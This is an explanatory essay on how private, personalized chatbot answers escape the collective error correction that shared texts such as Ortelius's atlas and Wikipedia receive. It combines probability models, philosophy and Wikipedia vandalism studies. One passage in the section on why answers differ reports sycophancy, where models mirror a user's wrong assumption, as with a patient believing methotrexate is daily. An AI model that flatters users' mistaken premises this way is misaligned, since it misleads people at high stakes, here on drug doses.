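# Private AI answers and the loss of collective error correction

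## How errors are corrected in shared texts and in private answers

In collective error correction, someone detects an error in a text, reports it, and gets it repaired for everyone who reads the text afterwards. It works on shared texts, which many people read in the same wording at a stable address, such as an encyclopedia article or a source code file that programmers around the world download. AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT instead write a new answer for each person who asks. Such a private answer normally has one reader, and the next person with the same question gets a different text.

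Correction takes five steps. People come across a wrong statement (exposure). Somebody notices that it is wrong (detection) and tells someone who can fix it (report). That person changes the text (repair), and the changed text reaches later readers (delivery). Correction fails if any step fails. A reader who notices an error but doesn't report it does nothing to help later readers, so it helps to combine detection and reporting into one number, the detection rate, which is the chance that one reader of a wrong statement both notices the error and reports it.

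### Readers who corrected an atlas

In 1570 the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius published the *Theatrum Orbis Terrarum* in Antwerp. Van den Broecke, a specialist in Ortelius's maps, describes it as the most expensive book printed until then, but an instant success. Historians generally regard it as the first atlas. It also had many mistakes, and Duke University Libraries' *Theatre of the World* lists distorted coastlines, missing islands and mythical lands among them.

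Ortelius asked his readers for help. Meeùs's *Elizabeth Eisenstein, The printing press as an agent of change, 1980* reproduces the historian's account, much of which she took from Lloyd Brown's *The Story of Maps*. Readers sent suggestions from all over, and cartographers hurried to send Ortelius their newest maps of regions he had left out. He and his engravers kept altering the plates for new editions. Within three years he had enough new material for a supplement of 17 maps, and by his death in 1598 at least 28 editions had appeared, in five languages. Other publishers of the time did much the same, and some gave readers a reason to write in by publicly promising to name those who found errors.

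All five steps were present, though slow. Delivery was the weak step, because someone who had bought the 1570 edition kept its outdated coastlines unless he bought a later one. Repair could also fail. Eisenstein concedes that printers did not always remove the errors readers had found, despite what the prefaces promised.

Printed copies of a book were uniform enough that printers could publish a list of errata, telling owners to fix, for example, the sixth line of page forty. Such a note would have been useless to most owners of manuscripts, because scribes introduced new mistakes as they copied. In *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, Eisenstein (1968) contrasted two scholars of the print age with two who lived centuries earlier: "Erasmus or Bellarmine could issue errata; Jerome or Alcuin could not." The same uniformity also spreads mistakes. In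 1631 the printers of an English Bible left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and the error appeared in copy after copy.

Historians dispute how fixed early print was. Adrian Johns writes in *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books* that piracy made any book "difficult to trust". Stallybrass defends Eisenstein's main thesis but reports that most scholars in the field think Johns has discredited it. Ortelius's scheme could work without perfectly uniform copies, though, because readers in different countries only had to see roughly the same coastline and be able to write to him about it.

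### One wrong dose, on a page and in a chat

Methotrexate is a drug for rheumatoid arthritis that patients take once a week. Taking the same dose every day can kill. Suppose an article in an online encyclopedia that anyone can edit has "daily" where it should have "weekly".

Hundreds of people read the sentence. Most of them pass over it, because they don't know the schedule or are looking for something else. Then a nurse reads it, or a patient who has the packet on the table. She can change the word herself, in which case report and repair are a single act, or she can leave a note on the article's discussion page for another editor, who checks it against a medical source and makes the change. The page's history keeps both versions, with the time of the edit, so anyone who doubts the repair can inspect it. The next visitor reads "weekly" and never learns that there was an error. (How quickly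 and how reliably this happens on Wikipedia is something researchers have measured.)

The correction doesn't help someone who read the article yesterday and closed the tab, and any websites that copied the old sentence will go on showing it. Printed books had the same problem. Whitaker's review, *Adrian Johns, The Nature of the Book*, recounts how rogue publishers made sloppy copies of Galileo's diagrams of the moon and circulated them across Europe. A correction in Galileo's own edition would not have reached the owners of those copies. A vandal could also use the edit button to remove the word "weekly" that the nurse added.

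The same wrong word can appear in a chatbot's answer. A man whose doctor has just put him on methotrexate asks how to take it, and the reply contains "once daily". He is asking because he does not know, and no nurse or other reader sees the reply. If he notices the error anyway, perhaps because the leaflet in the packet has "weekly" in bold type, he can type that the answer is wrong. The chatbot will probably produce an apology and the right schedule, but this corrects the text only for him. He can also press a thumbs-down button, if there is one, and send a complaint to the provider, but there is no discussion page where a second patient could add that she got the same answer.

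Even if somebody at the company reads the complaint, there is no sentence to edit. A large language model, the kind of program behind these chatbots, computes its answers from all of the billions of numbers set during its training, and it has no entry on methotrexate that an engineer could correct. Engineers can train the model further, add an instruction or a filter, or, if the word came from a web page that the system had looked up, block the page. None of these repairs notifies the man who got the answer. But a repair that works can correct the answer for everybody who asks about the drug, in any wording or language, which a single edit to an encyclopedia cannot do.

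### Why two people get different answers

Chatbot answers are closer to manuscripts than to print in one respect, which is that readers have no common page to refer to. Two patients who type the same question about methotrexate will usually get different texts, for several reasons.

Chance is one reason that people who ask the same question can get different answers. A language model writes by calculating how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, and then drawing one according to those probabilities. (Strictly, it draws tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If, after "take this medicine once", the model gives "weekly" a probability of 96% and "daily" 4%, then on average one patient in 25 gets the dangerous word. Providers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. Halving the temperature from its neutral value squares the odds, so 24 to 1 in favour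 of "weekly" becomes 576 to 1. At zero, the program always takes the most probable word. Providers often leave some randomness in because it makes the prose less repetitive. Each word becomes part of the text so far, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. The system gives the model passages from the pages it finds, and the model uses them to write its answer. Someone who asks the same question an hour later, or from another country, may get an answer based on different pages.

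The text so far includes the whole current conversation, so the user's own wording can strongly affect the reply. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that language models tend to mirror the assumptions in a user's prompt, which is known as sycophancy. If a patient who already believes that methotrexate is a daily drug asks what time of day is best for it, his wording makes "daily" more likely in the reply, and he is also the reader least likely to object to it.

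Some systems carry information over from one conversation to the next. When Kirk and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT had only recently begun to remember users' preferences and personal details. They describe a personalised model as one that calculates the probability of the next word given both the preceding words and the user, where an ordinary model uses only the preceding words. The information about the user may be explicit, such as a stated preference or an uploaded document, or the system may infer it from how the person writes.

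Finally, a provider can replace the model behind a product name, or rewrite the hidden instructions that precede every chat, without announcing either change. Someone who tries to reproduce an error a few days later may therefore be testing a different system.

Measuring how far answers diverge in practice falls to researchers who audit these systems by putting chosen questions to them from outside and scoring the results. Answers can differ without being wrong. Kirk and colleagues cite health advice that takes account of a person's medical history and legal answers that depend on the user's jurisdiction. Patients with different kidney function may need different doses of a drug, and a tenant's deadline for an appeal depends on the country.

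### Private, personalized, ephemeral

People often confuse three properties of AI answers. An answer is private if normally only the user sees it, personalized if information the system holds about the user (such as stored memories, earlier chats or location) shaped it, and ephemeral if nobody has kept it where others can later find it.

Somebody who opens a chatbot without logging in and asks one question gets a private answer with little or nothing personal in it. Personalized answers, meanwhile, can be public. In Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025), the director of a centre for the study of mind and AI at Florida Atlantic University describes how ChatGPT offered to write a description of her personality from her past chats, for her to share on social media. She kept hers to herself, but many other users had posted theirs on Reddit and LinkedIn, where thousands of strangers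 could read them. She also objects to the chatbot-written answers that now appear in web searches, but for the opposite reason, that everybody gets the same generic kind of answer.

When a teacher projects a chatbot's answer on the classroom wall, any of the thirty people reading it might catch a mistake, but once the teacher closes the window, a pupil who was ill that day can't look it up. A chat shared through a public link can be looked up later, but if nobody follows the link, its only reader is the user who created it.

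Privacy, ephemerality and personalization each interfere with a different step in correcting AI answers. Privacy means that only one person sees the answer. Because the answer is not kept, critics have nothing to point to, and there is no text that anyone could correct for later readers. Personalization makes the answer hard for outsiders to judge, since a dose that looks wrong may be right for a patient whose history they cannot see.

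An answer can be ephemeral in this sense even when the provider has a copy on its servers. According to the *Nautilus* essay, researchers outside the companies cannot, with few exceptions, get data on how chatbots affect their users. Logging answers or making them citable would change that in different ways. A logged answer is stored with its question, the time and the system version, so that an authorized person can review it later. A citable answer has a permanent address and version, so that others can read exactly the words the user got.

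### One-off and systematic errors

If "daily" appeared in one man's answer through an unlikely random draw, and nobody else who asks the question gets it, the error is one-off. It may still kill him, but correcting it would protect no later readers, so collective correction adds little. A systematic error recurs in many users' answers because it has a common cause in the model or its sources. For example, the training text may have contained the mistake many times, or the system may keep retrieving the same incorrect web page.

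The two can look alike to a user. The model in the earlier example writes "daily" 4% of the time, so if 10,000 people ask, about 400 get the wrong schedule. If one of the 400 compares answers with a friend who asked the same thing, there is a 96% chance that the friend got the right one, and both will reasonably assume the error was a fluke. But the errors have a common cause, and anyone who could see all 10,000 answers side by side would find it in an afternoon.

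The *Nautilus* essay describes something similar with whole conversations. Its author receives scores of emailed transcripts from worried users, many about whether the chatbot is conscious, and the transcripts seem to her to follow one pattern. She suspects that chatbots lead users with similar personalities and histories to the same conclusions, which each user takes for a private discovery. Her evidence is thin, as she partly admits, because the people who write to her are self-selected and nobody has counted the conversations that went differently. Still, she could only form this suspicion because many users had sent their transcripts to the same person.

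All of this matters most in high-stakes uses, where a wrong answer can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, legal rights, money or vote. Whether a use is high-stakes depends on what the answer is for rather than on the topic. A novelist choosing a plausible drug for a character and a patient holding the tablets may type the same question about methotrexate, but only the patient's use is high-stakes. Other high-stakes uses include a tenant asking how many days she has to appeal an eviction and a voter asking where to vote.

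How much of their ability to find and correct errors do people lose when they switch from texts that many others read to AI answers that only they see? Should governments or professional bodies require AI providers to make answers shared, logged or citable for high-stakes uses?

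## What theory predicts when many people read the same text

Suppose a web page contains a wrong statement, and each reader has the same small probability q of noticing and reporting it. If readers act independently, the probability that none of n readers reports it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If one reader in a thousand reports the error (q = 0.001), the chance of at least one report is about 10% after 100 readers, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000. The first report takes 1/q readings on average, here 1,000, just as rolling a six takes six throws of a die on average. The value 0.001 is only an illustration, though experimenters have measured how often a single user notices a wrong AI answer.

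### Ten thousand people with one question

Suppose 10,000 people want to know how often to take methotrexate, and whatever they read has a 5% chance of being wrong. If each person asks a chatbot and the errors are independent, about 500 people get a wrong answer. If one in a thousand of those people reports the error, there is half a report on average. Even if someone does report an error, the report can't help the other 499, because their errors are unrelated to it.

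If all 10,000 people read the same page, there is a 95% chance that the page is right and a 5% chance that it misleads everybody. Without repair, the average number of people misled is still 500, or 5% of 10,000. The average number of reports is also still half a report, but usually there are none, and when the page is wrong there are about ten. If somebody repairs the page at the first report, the error reaches about 1,000 people instead of 10,000, and the average number misled falls from 500 to 50.

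Error reports from the page's readers are more useful than those from the chatbot's users, because the first report keeps about 9,000 people from seeing the error. This holds even though the page's readers are no more vigilant than the chatbot's users.

Systematic errors make the two cases more alike. If there is a 5% chance that a model has learned the wrong schedule and gives it to everyone, the 10,000 private answers behave like 10,000 copies of one page. If nobody pools the complaints, an average of 500 people get the wrong schedule. If someone at the provider collects the complaints and fixes the model after the first one, the average falls to 50, as with the page. But providers also receive many mistaken complaints, so they may wait for several that match. Waiting for five would raise the average to almost 250.

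Some systematic errors appear in only a fraction of answers, as when a model writes "daily" 4% of the time. On average, 25,000 people then have to ask before one reports the error, and 1,000 of them will have got the wrong dose. A rarer error misleads just as many people before the first report, but over a longer time, and the report looks more like a fluke.

### How the assumptions hold up

Readers differ in what they know, but this hardly matters by itself. If one reader in a thousand is a pharmacist who always reports the error, and the other 999 never do, a random reader still has a 0.1% chance of reporting it. It matters more whether the pharmacist sees the text at all. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that on any matter that isn't self-evident, 99 people in 100 are incapable of judging. An encyclopedia article gets some visits from the hundredth person, who may have come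 to look up something else, while a private answer reaches that person only if he asked for it. Doctors do ask chatbots medical questions, but the detection rate q is probably lower for private answers than for pages, so using the same q for both probably favors chatbots.

Errors also differ in how easy they are to spot, so using the average q understates how many readers are misled. Suppose half of all errors are easy to spot, with q = 0.0019, and half are hard, with q = 0.0001, so that the mean is still 0.001. The easy errors last for about 530 readings, while the hard ones mislead about 6,300 of the 10,000 readers. Counting the 95% chance that the shared page is right, the average number of readers it misleads rises from 50 to about 170.

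Readers who notice an error may also leave the reporting to somebody else, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that several people notice an error at once, and that for each of them the burden of reporting it is a tenth of the benefit of having it fixed. In the equilibrium where everyone follows the same strategy, the chance that nobody reports the error is 1% with two people and about 8% with ten, and it approaches 10% as the group grows. The problem is milder on a page that anyone can edit, since a later reader can see that the error is still there. A chatbot user can't leave the reporting to others, because only he sees his answer, but he also gains little from reporting the error once he knows the correct answer.

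The formula fails more seriously if readers share a blind spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or work under the same conditions. Ten thousand pharmacists are no more likely to catch an error than one if they all studied in the same decade and learned the same wrong fact. If no reader can spot 20% of errors, the average number of people misled is about 140, and adding readers never raises the share of errors found above 80%.

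Readers can also introduce errors. If one reader in 10,000 makes a right page wrong, by mistake or as vandalism, and one in 1,000 repairs a wrong page, then in the long run the page is wrong f/(f + q) of the time, where f is the rate of bad changes and q is the rate of repairs. That comes to 9%, up from the 5% it started with. Over 10,000 readings the page misleads about 870 people, compared with 500 if nobody could edit it. With a 5% starting error rate, open editing improves the page in the long run only if readers spoil a right page at less than one nineteenth the rate at which they repair a wrong one. If an editor checks each change first and lets through only one bad change in twenty, the page misleads about 95 people.

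Checking takes time, though, and people keep reading the page in the meantime. If the page gets 200 visits a day and someone fixes the error ten days after it is reported, another 2,000 people read it, and the average rises from 50 to about 150.

On quiet pages, an error can go unreported for years. If a page gets three views a day, a subtle error with q = 0.0001 is first reported after 10,000 readings on average, or about nine years. On a page with 30,000 views a day, the same error is reported in about eight hours. Higher traffic brings the report sooner, but about 10,000 people are misled first in either case. Many quiet pages never get 10,000 readers. If someone deletes or rewrites the quiet page after three years, there is only a 28% chance that anybody has reported the error by then, and most of its readers were hardly better protected from the error than if they had received a private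 answer.

### The case for answers that differ

People who read the same text also share its errors. If a page gives the wrong dose, it misleads every patient who reads it, whereas when answers vary, a patient who got the wrong dose is among others who got the right one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of this worry to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that sharing a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because the failures coincide.

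Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician published in 1785, also requires independent errors. If each member of a group has the same probability of being right, above one half and independently of the others, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (for odd numbers) and approaches certainty.

The same reasoning applies to methotrexate, where the two possible answers are "daily" and "weekly". A patient who asks one chatbot has a 5% chance of getting the wrong schedule. If he asks three chatbots whose errors are independent and follows the majority, the chance falls to 0.7%, and with five chatbots it falls to 0.12%. On these assumptions, if all 10,000 patients asked five chatbots, about 12 would end up with the wrong schedule, compared with 50 with the shared page that somebody repairs at the first report. Nobody would need to be an expert,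 send a complaint or wait for a repair.

Variety may also keep a community from settling on a wrong answer too early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes Kevin Zollman's models of scientists who choose between hypotheses and hear about each other's results. Groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours were the most likely to agree on the right hypothesis. When everyone heard from everyone, the group sometimes settled on the wrong one. Zollman suggests this happened with stomach ulcers, where doctors dropped the idea of a bacterial cause too soon. But Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner found that the effect nearly disappears with more scientists, or with a bigger difference between the hypotheses' chances of success, so the models give only weak support for keeping people's sources separate.

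Condorcet's theorem is about the accuracy of a majority, so it helps only if someone counts the answers. If 10,000 people each read one answer and never compare it with anyone else's, 9,500 of them have the right schedule and the other 500 go uncorrected. Variety helps when people compare answers, for example when a patient asks several chatbots or talks to a friend who asked the same thing. If two answers have independent errors, they disagree 9.5% of the time, which should prompt the patient to check the leaflet in the packet, and they agree on the wrong schedule only 0.25% of the time.

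Comparing answers can be confusing, however, because a user who sees AI advisers split may well conclude that nobody knows the answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a user would see a split, defined as at least two advisers on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split 61% of the time. If advisers are right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is more likely to look split than to have a correct majority.

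A bigger difficulty is that chatbots' errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had judged each pair, and their most common verdict counted as correct. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the pairs. If the models had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, allowing for some pairs being harder than others. It was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

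Kohli calculates the number of effective votes as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, three chatbots count as about 1.7 votes, and adding more can never raise the total above 2.6. The models were tested on language puzzles on which people often disagree too, so the correlation may be different for drug doses.

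Other tasks gave still higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training text as one cause. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 among three models making stock-trading calls, so the three together counted for about one independent vote. Part of this correlation probably comes from the questions, since an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would have expected anyway. Kohli's result is the most informative of these because it allows for difficulty, which explained only about 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%.

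Asking the same chatbot a question several times protects mainly against unlucky draws. If the model wrongly writes "daily" 4% of the time, the majority of three fresh answers is wrong only 0.5% of the time. But if it writes "daily" 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and adding more answers raises that rate. Condorcet's theorem predicts this reversal when the members of a group are more often wrong than right.

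Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the Condorcet jury theorem with more realistic premises, under which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The result applies to readers as well as chatbots. A shared page also relies on independence, but among its readers. People with different knowledge read the same sentence, so if it is wrong, one of them may know.

### Mill, Popper and Longino

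Philosophers came to public error correction by asking when a person is entitled to rely on a belief. In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that people are often wrong, but that their beliefs are on the whole fairly sensible because they can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience isn't enough on its own, because people need discussion to work out what it means. The beliefs we have most reason to trust therefore have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Mill thought even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it.

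Part of Mill's argument against censorship applies to private chatbot answers, even though nobody forbids a patient to contradict them. Mill says that facts and arguments must be brought before the mind to have any effect, and the people who could refute a private answer never see it. This matters even when the answer is right. A patient who reads "weekly" in an encyclopedia has some reason to think that people who disagreed had a chance to object. A chatbot's answer gives him that reason only to the extent that it repeats something that survived criticism elsewhere. He could ask the chatbot to argue against its own answer, much as the Catholic Church, in Mill's example, hears a "devil's advocate" before it declares anyone a saint. But the objections would come from the same model that may have made the mistake.

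Karl Popper made a similar argument about science. In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, reproduced in *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he attributes the objectivity of science to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" rather than to each scientist's efforts to be objective. Scientists criticize each other freely and settle disputes by public experience, meaning observations and experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. A private answer is hard to check this way because a critic who types in the same question may get a different text, which neither confirms nor refutes the first answer.

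Mill expected criticism to improve opinions and people's reasons for them, while Popper expected it to eliminate false theories. Correcting a dose is closer to what Popper described.

Criticism can be public and still achieve nothing. The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), sets four conditions for it to work:

1. There are publicly recognized forums for criticism.
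2. The community takes the criticism up, so that its beliefs change over time in response. Tolerating dissent isn't enough.
3. There are public standards by which critics and the people they criticize can judge a claim.
4. Intellectual authority is equal enough that nobody wins through political or economic power, or by shutting out a relevant point of view.

The fourth condition doesn't mean that everyone's word counts the same on every subject. Longino allows for differences in training and track record.

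Wikipedia's discussion pages clearly meet the first condition, and its rules on sources are an attempt to meet the third. A chat window meets neither, since its only forum has a single critic, who may not know the standard. The second condition is the most revealing, because a chatbot's apology may look like uptake, but the next patient gets the same answer. And because the provider alone decides which complaints lead to changes, meeting the fourth condition depends on its goodwill. A provider could do better on all four without making every chat public, for instance by publishing the complaints it receives and what it did about them.

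Longino's conditions are for communities that produce knowledge, whereas a patient with a box of tablets needs knowledge that other people have already produced.

### When good advice erodes shared knowledge

This section has so far treated the number of readers and their expertise as fixed. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model what happens to people's knowledge when AI advice gets good. The model is purely theoretical and nobody in it detects or repairs a wrong answer, but it bears on whether enough people will know enough to notice one.

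A good decision in the model takes both general knowledge that applies to everyone, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge about one person, such as a patient's symptoms. People who make an effort to learn acquire both at once, and some of the general knowledge reaches others. But they make the effort for the sake of their own context, because one person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her own decisions. Acemoglu and his co-authors give the example of a programmer who tracks down a rare bug to get her own system working again. If she also posts the fix on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, many others benefit but she gains little.

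Accurate personal advice from an AI system replaces the part of learning that people were doing for themselves. They sensibly make less effort, and at first they are better off. But less general knowledge now reaches the next generation. Its stock X follows the equation

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λIeₜ) + Σ²

where e is effort per person, I is the size of the group that pools what it learns, λ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. (Strictly, X is the precision with which people know the general facts.) The model assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, so a smaller X makes effort less rewarding, and the next generation makes even less of it.

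Whether the stock of general knowledge, X, falls to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When X is very small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so people supply effort proportional to X to the power ε/2. If ε is above 4, the effort supplied falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, so a small stock shrinks to zero. In that case there is also a level of AI accuracy beyond which general knowledge collapses from any starting point. If ε is below 4, the stock settles above zero, but at a lower level the more accurate the AI advice is.

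Under some further conditions, long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls, so the paper considers making AI advice deliberately less precise. Better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare in the model.

An elasticity above 4 means that if the reward for learning fell by 10%, people would cut their effort by about a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this elasticity, although the collapse depends on it. Acemoglu and his co-authors expect effort to be less elastic where institutions enforce a minimum of learning, as medical schools do. So a full collapse looks less likely among doctors than in fields where nobody has to pass an exam.

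*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also criticizes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. The assumption is already false for mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm what an AI system finds. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to let AI add some general knowledge. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it, as long as the AI's contribution doesn't grow with its accuracy. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and is gone before the next arrives. She argues that adding grandmothers would change the model's results on stability.

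A milder decline would still slow error correction. If a page gets half as many visitors, and the share of them who know enough to spot a mistake also halves, the first report takes four times as long, so the nine years for the quiet page would become 36.

The model's case for pooling also needs qualifying. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that replacing specialized local systems, each trained on nearby or topic-specific data, with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. Pooling can therefore improve without everybody consulting the same source, and several specialist reference works, each with its own readers to correct it, may do better than one.

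## Planted errors and repair times on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's page histories record the time of each edit and the account or internet address it came from, so researchers can look up when someone added an error and when someone removed it. A few researchers have planted errors themselves and timed how long they lasted. Their results provide a partial test of the theory that a page with more readers gets its first error report sooner.

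### Two experiments with false claims

In 2004 Alexander Halavais, a professor, opened a Wikipedia account under a pseudonym and added 13 false claims to various articles, including that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. According to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006), Halavais expected such obscure errors to stay online for some time, but volunteers removed all of them within three hours.

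The result is weaker than it looks because all 13 errors came from one account. In *On Trusting Wikipedia* (2009), Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, explains that a user noticed one bad change, checked the account's other edits, and undid them all. Magnus calls this an association effect. The 13 repairs may therefore reflect only one detection. A well-meaning person who adds one mistaken sentence in an evening leaves no series of bad edits that would lead users to it.

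Magnus had already tried to avoid the problem in his own experiment, described in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). In November and December 2007, he added single false sentences, which he called fibs, to articles about philosophers. He tried to keep editors from connecting the fibs, and he removed any that remained after 48 hours. Most were plausible and hard to look up. He wrote, for example, that Alan Turing suffered from gout, that Kant's poetry circulated among his friends in manuscript, and that Rudolf Carnap's circle in Vienna had invented a card game called Whistenschaft.

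The raw data, which he published as *Fibs in Wikipedia*, list 36 fibs. Editors removed 15 of them and marked three more as needing a source. The other 18, including Kant's poetry and the card game, were untouched after 48 hours. Some editors again found one fib and then corrected others by the same contributor. One editor, who wrote on his profile that he mostly patrolled for vandalism, undid fibs about Carl Hempel, Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas one after another. Adjusting for such cases, Magnus counts 10 of 28 fibs, or 36%, as corrected or marked. With so few fibs, the true rate could be from about a fifth to a half.

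He repeated the experiment for *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and got "surprisingly similar results", although both the site and the community that maintains it had changed.

In the 2007 data, editors dealt with ten of the 36 fibs within three hours and six more within nine hours. Over the next 39 hours, they dealt with only two of the other 20. Those fibs may have been harder to spot, but editors also seem to look mainly at recent changes, so they may be less likely to check a false sentence once it is a day old.

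*48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) reports that corrections took about twice as long on less prominent articles. But prominence did not guarantee a quick repair. The fibs about Kant, Descartes, Nietzsche, Hume and Bertrand Russell all lasted the full 48 hours, while those about the much more obscure Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green were gone in about five hours. These two were fixed quickly because the editor who undid a fib about George Santayana went on to undo them too.

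Magnus quotes a longer-lived example from the technology journalist Dan Tynan, who added a harmless invented fact to a technology executive's biography. It stayed there for three months, through nearly 200 edits to the article, before somebody removed it. Unlike most readers, the people who made those edits were willing to change the page.

### Patrollers, bots and the list of changes

Magnus's fib that a wild dog had mauled Kierkegaard as a boy lasted two minutes, and his fib about Michel Foucault's paintings lasted three. Someone watching Wikipedia's list of recent changes is much more likely to have removed the Kierkegaard fib than an expert on his childhood who happened to open the article in those two minutes.

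The list makes errors easier to find because it separates new text from old. Suppose someone changes "weekly" to "daily" in the article on methotrexate. A reader would have to know the right dose and notice one wrong word among thousands. An editor who looks at the change sees the old and new wording side by side, with the altered word highlighted. She can wonder why a stranger changed a dose without giving a source, even if she knows nothing about arthritis.

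Several of Magnus's fibs were removed this way. The editor who undid the Foucault fib sent a standard warning against "adding content without citing a reliable source". Another removed a fib about Heidegger's nickname at Freiburg for giving "undue weight to trivial assertion", an objection that would have applied equally if the nickname had been real. The fib that David Hume had taken up wrestling outlasted the 48 hours. Almost 52 hours after Magnus planted it, a vandal replaced a few nearby sentences with obscene nonsense. The editor who cleaned up the nonsense marked the wrestling claim two minutes later.

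The detection rate on Wikipedia depends partly on its rules. An editor who applies the rule about sources can remove a false statement without recognizing that it is false. Editors who apply this rule will also remove some true statements.

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, measured how well this sort of checking works on a large scale. They studied hoax articles, which are whole articles about things that don't exist. One described Balboa Creole French, a language supposedly spoken on an island in California, and people reportedly travelled there to study it. The researchers collected the 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that an editor had flagged as a hoax and others had deleted after a discussion.

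Since November 2007, trusted editors have checked new articles in a process called patrolling. They check 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day, and either mark each one as legitimate or flag it as suspicious. Of the hoaxes eventually discovered, 90% were flagged within an hour of being patrolled, which in practice means that the patrol caught them. Kumar and colleagues count 12,901 hoaxes that patrollers flagged and 2,692 that they let through, so the patrol caught about 83% of these.

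Flagging slowed after that. About 92% of the hoaxes had been flagged a day after patrol, 94% after a week and 96% after a month. About 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that had lasted one day had a 90% chance of lasting another day, a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Magnus's fibs show a similar pattern, with a burst of attention at the start and very little afterwards.

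Patrollers seem to judge articles largely by appearance. Plain text makes up only 58% of the words in a typical Wikipedia article's source, and the rest is markup such as links, references and formatting. In hoaxes that patrollers caught, the figure was 92%. In the 301 most successful hoaxes, which lasted at least a month and got at least five views a day, it was 71%. These hoaxes were also nearly twice as long as genuine articles. In 60% of the hoaxes caught at patrol, the author had registered less than an hour before creating the article, compared with 25% of the successful hoaxes and about 3% of genuine articles. Editors also wrongly flagged 960 genuine articles and later cleared them. These articles tended to have few links.

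Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked which was the hoax. Participants could read both articles but couldn't search the web or follow links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike normal readers, they knew that one of the two articles was false.

On the same pairs, a computer program the researchers had trained was right 86% of the time. It used information from Wikipedia's edit records that readers can't see on the page, such as the author's editing history and how often other articles had mentioned the subject before the article existed. For three quarters of genuine articles, the first mention of the subject was more than a year old when the article was created, compared with 35% of successful hoaxes. For 24% of the successful hoaxes, the first mention was less than an hour old, probably because the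 hoaxer had just planted it.

Programs also do some of the repairs. ClueBot NG scores new edits for signs of vandalism and automatically undoes the most suspicious. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days or weeks. *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), by Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker, treats these outages as a natural experiment. While the bot was down, bad edits took nearly twice as long to undo, but human editors and other tools eventually undid most of them.

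The outages are better evidence than a comparison of articles with and without bots, because nobody planned them around particular articles. They show that the bot saved a lot of time and that people could do its work, but slowly. They are weak evidence about subtle errors, because such a study includes an edit only if someone eventually undid it, and a program like ClueBot NG is best at catching obscenities and deleted paragraphs. It would probably miss a change from "weekly" to "daily".

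### Do more readers bring faster repairs?

According to the theory, an error survives about as many views on a busy page as on a quiet one. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the 1,175 hoaxes that had lasted at least a week and concluded that it was wrong, because hoaxes that survived longer had also collected more views in total.

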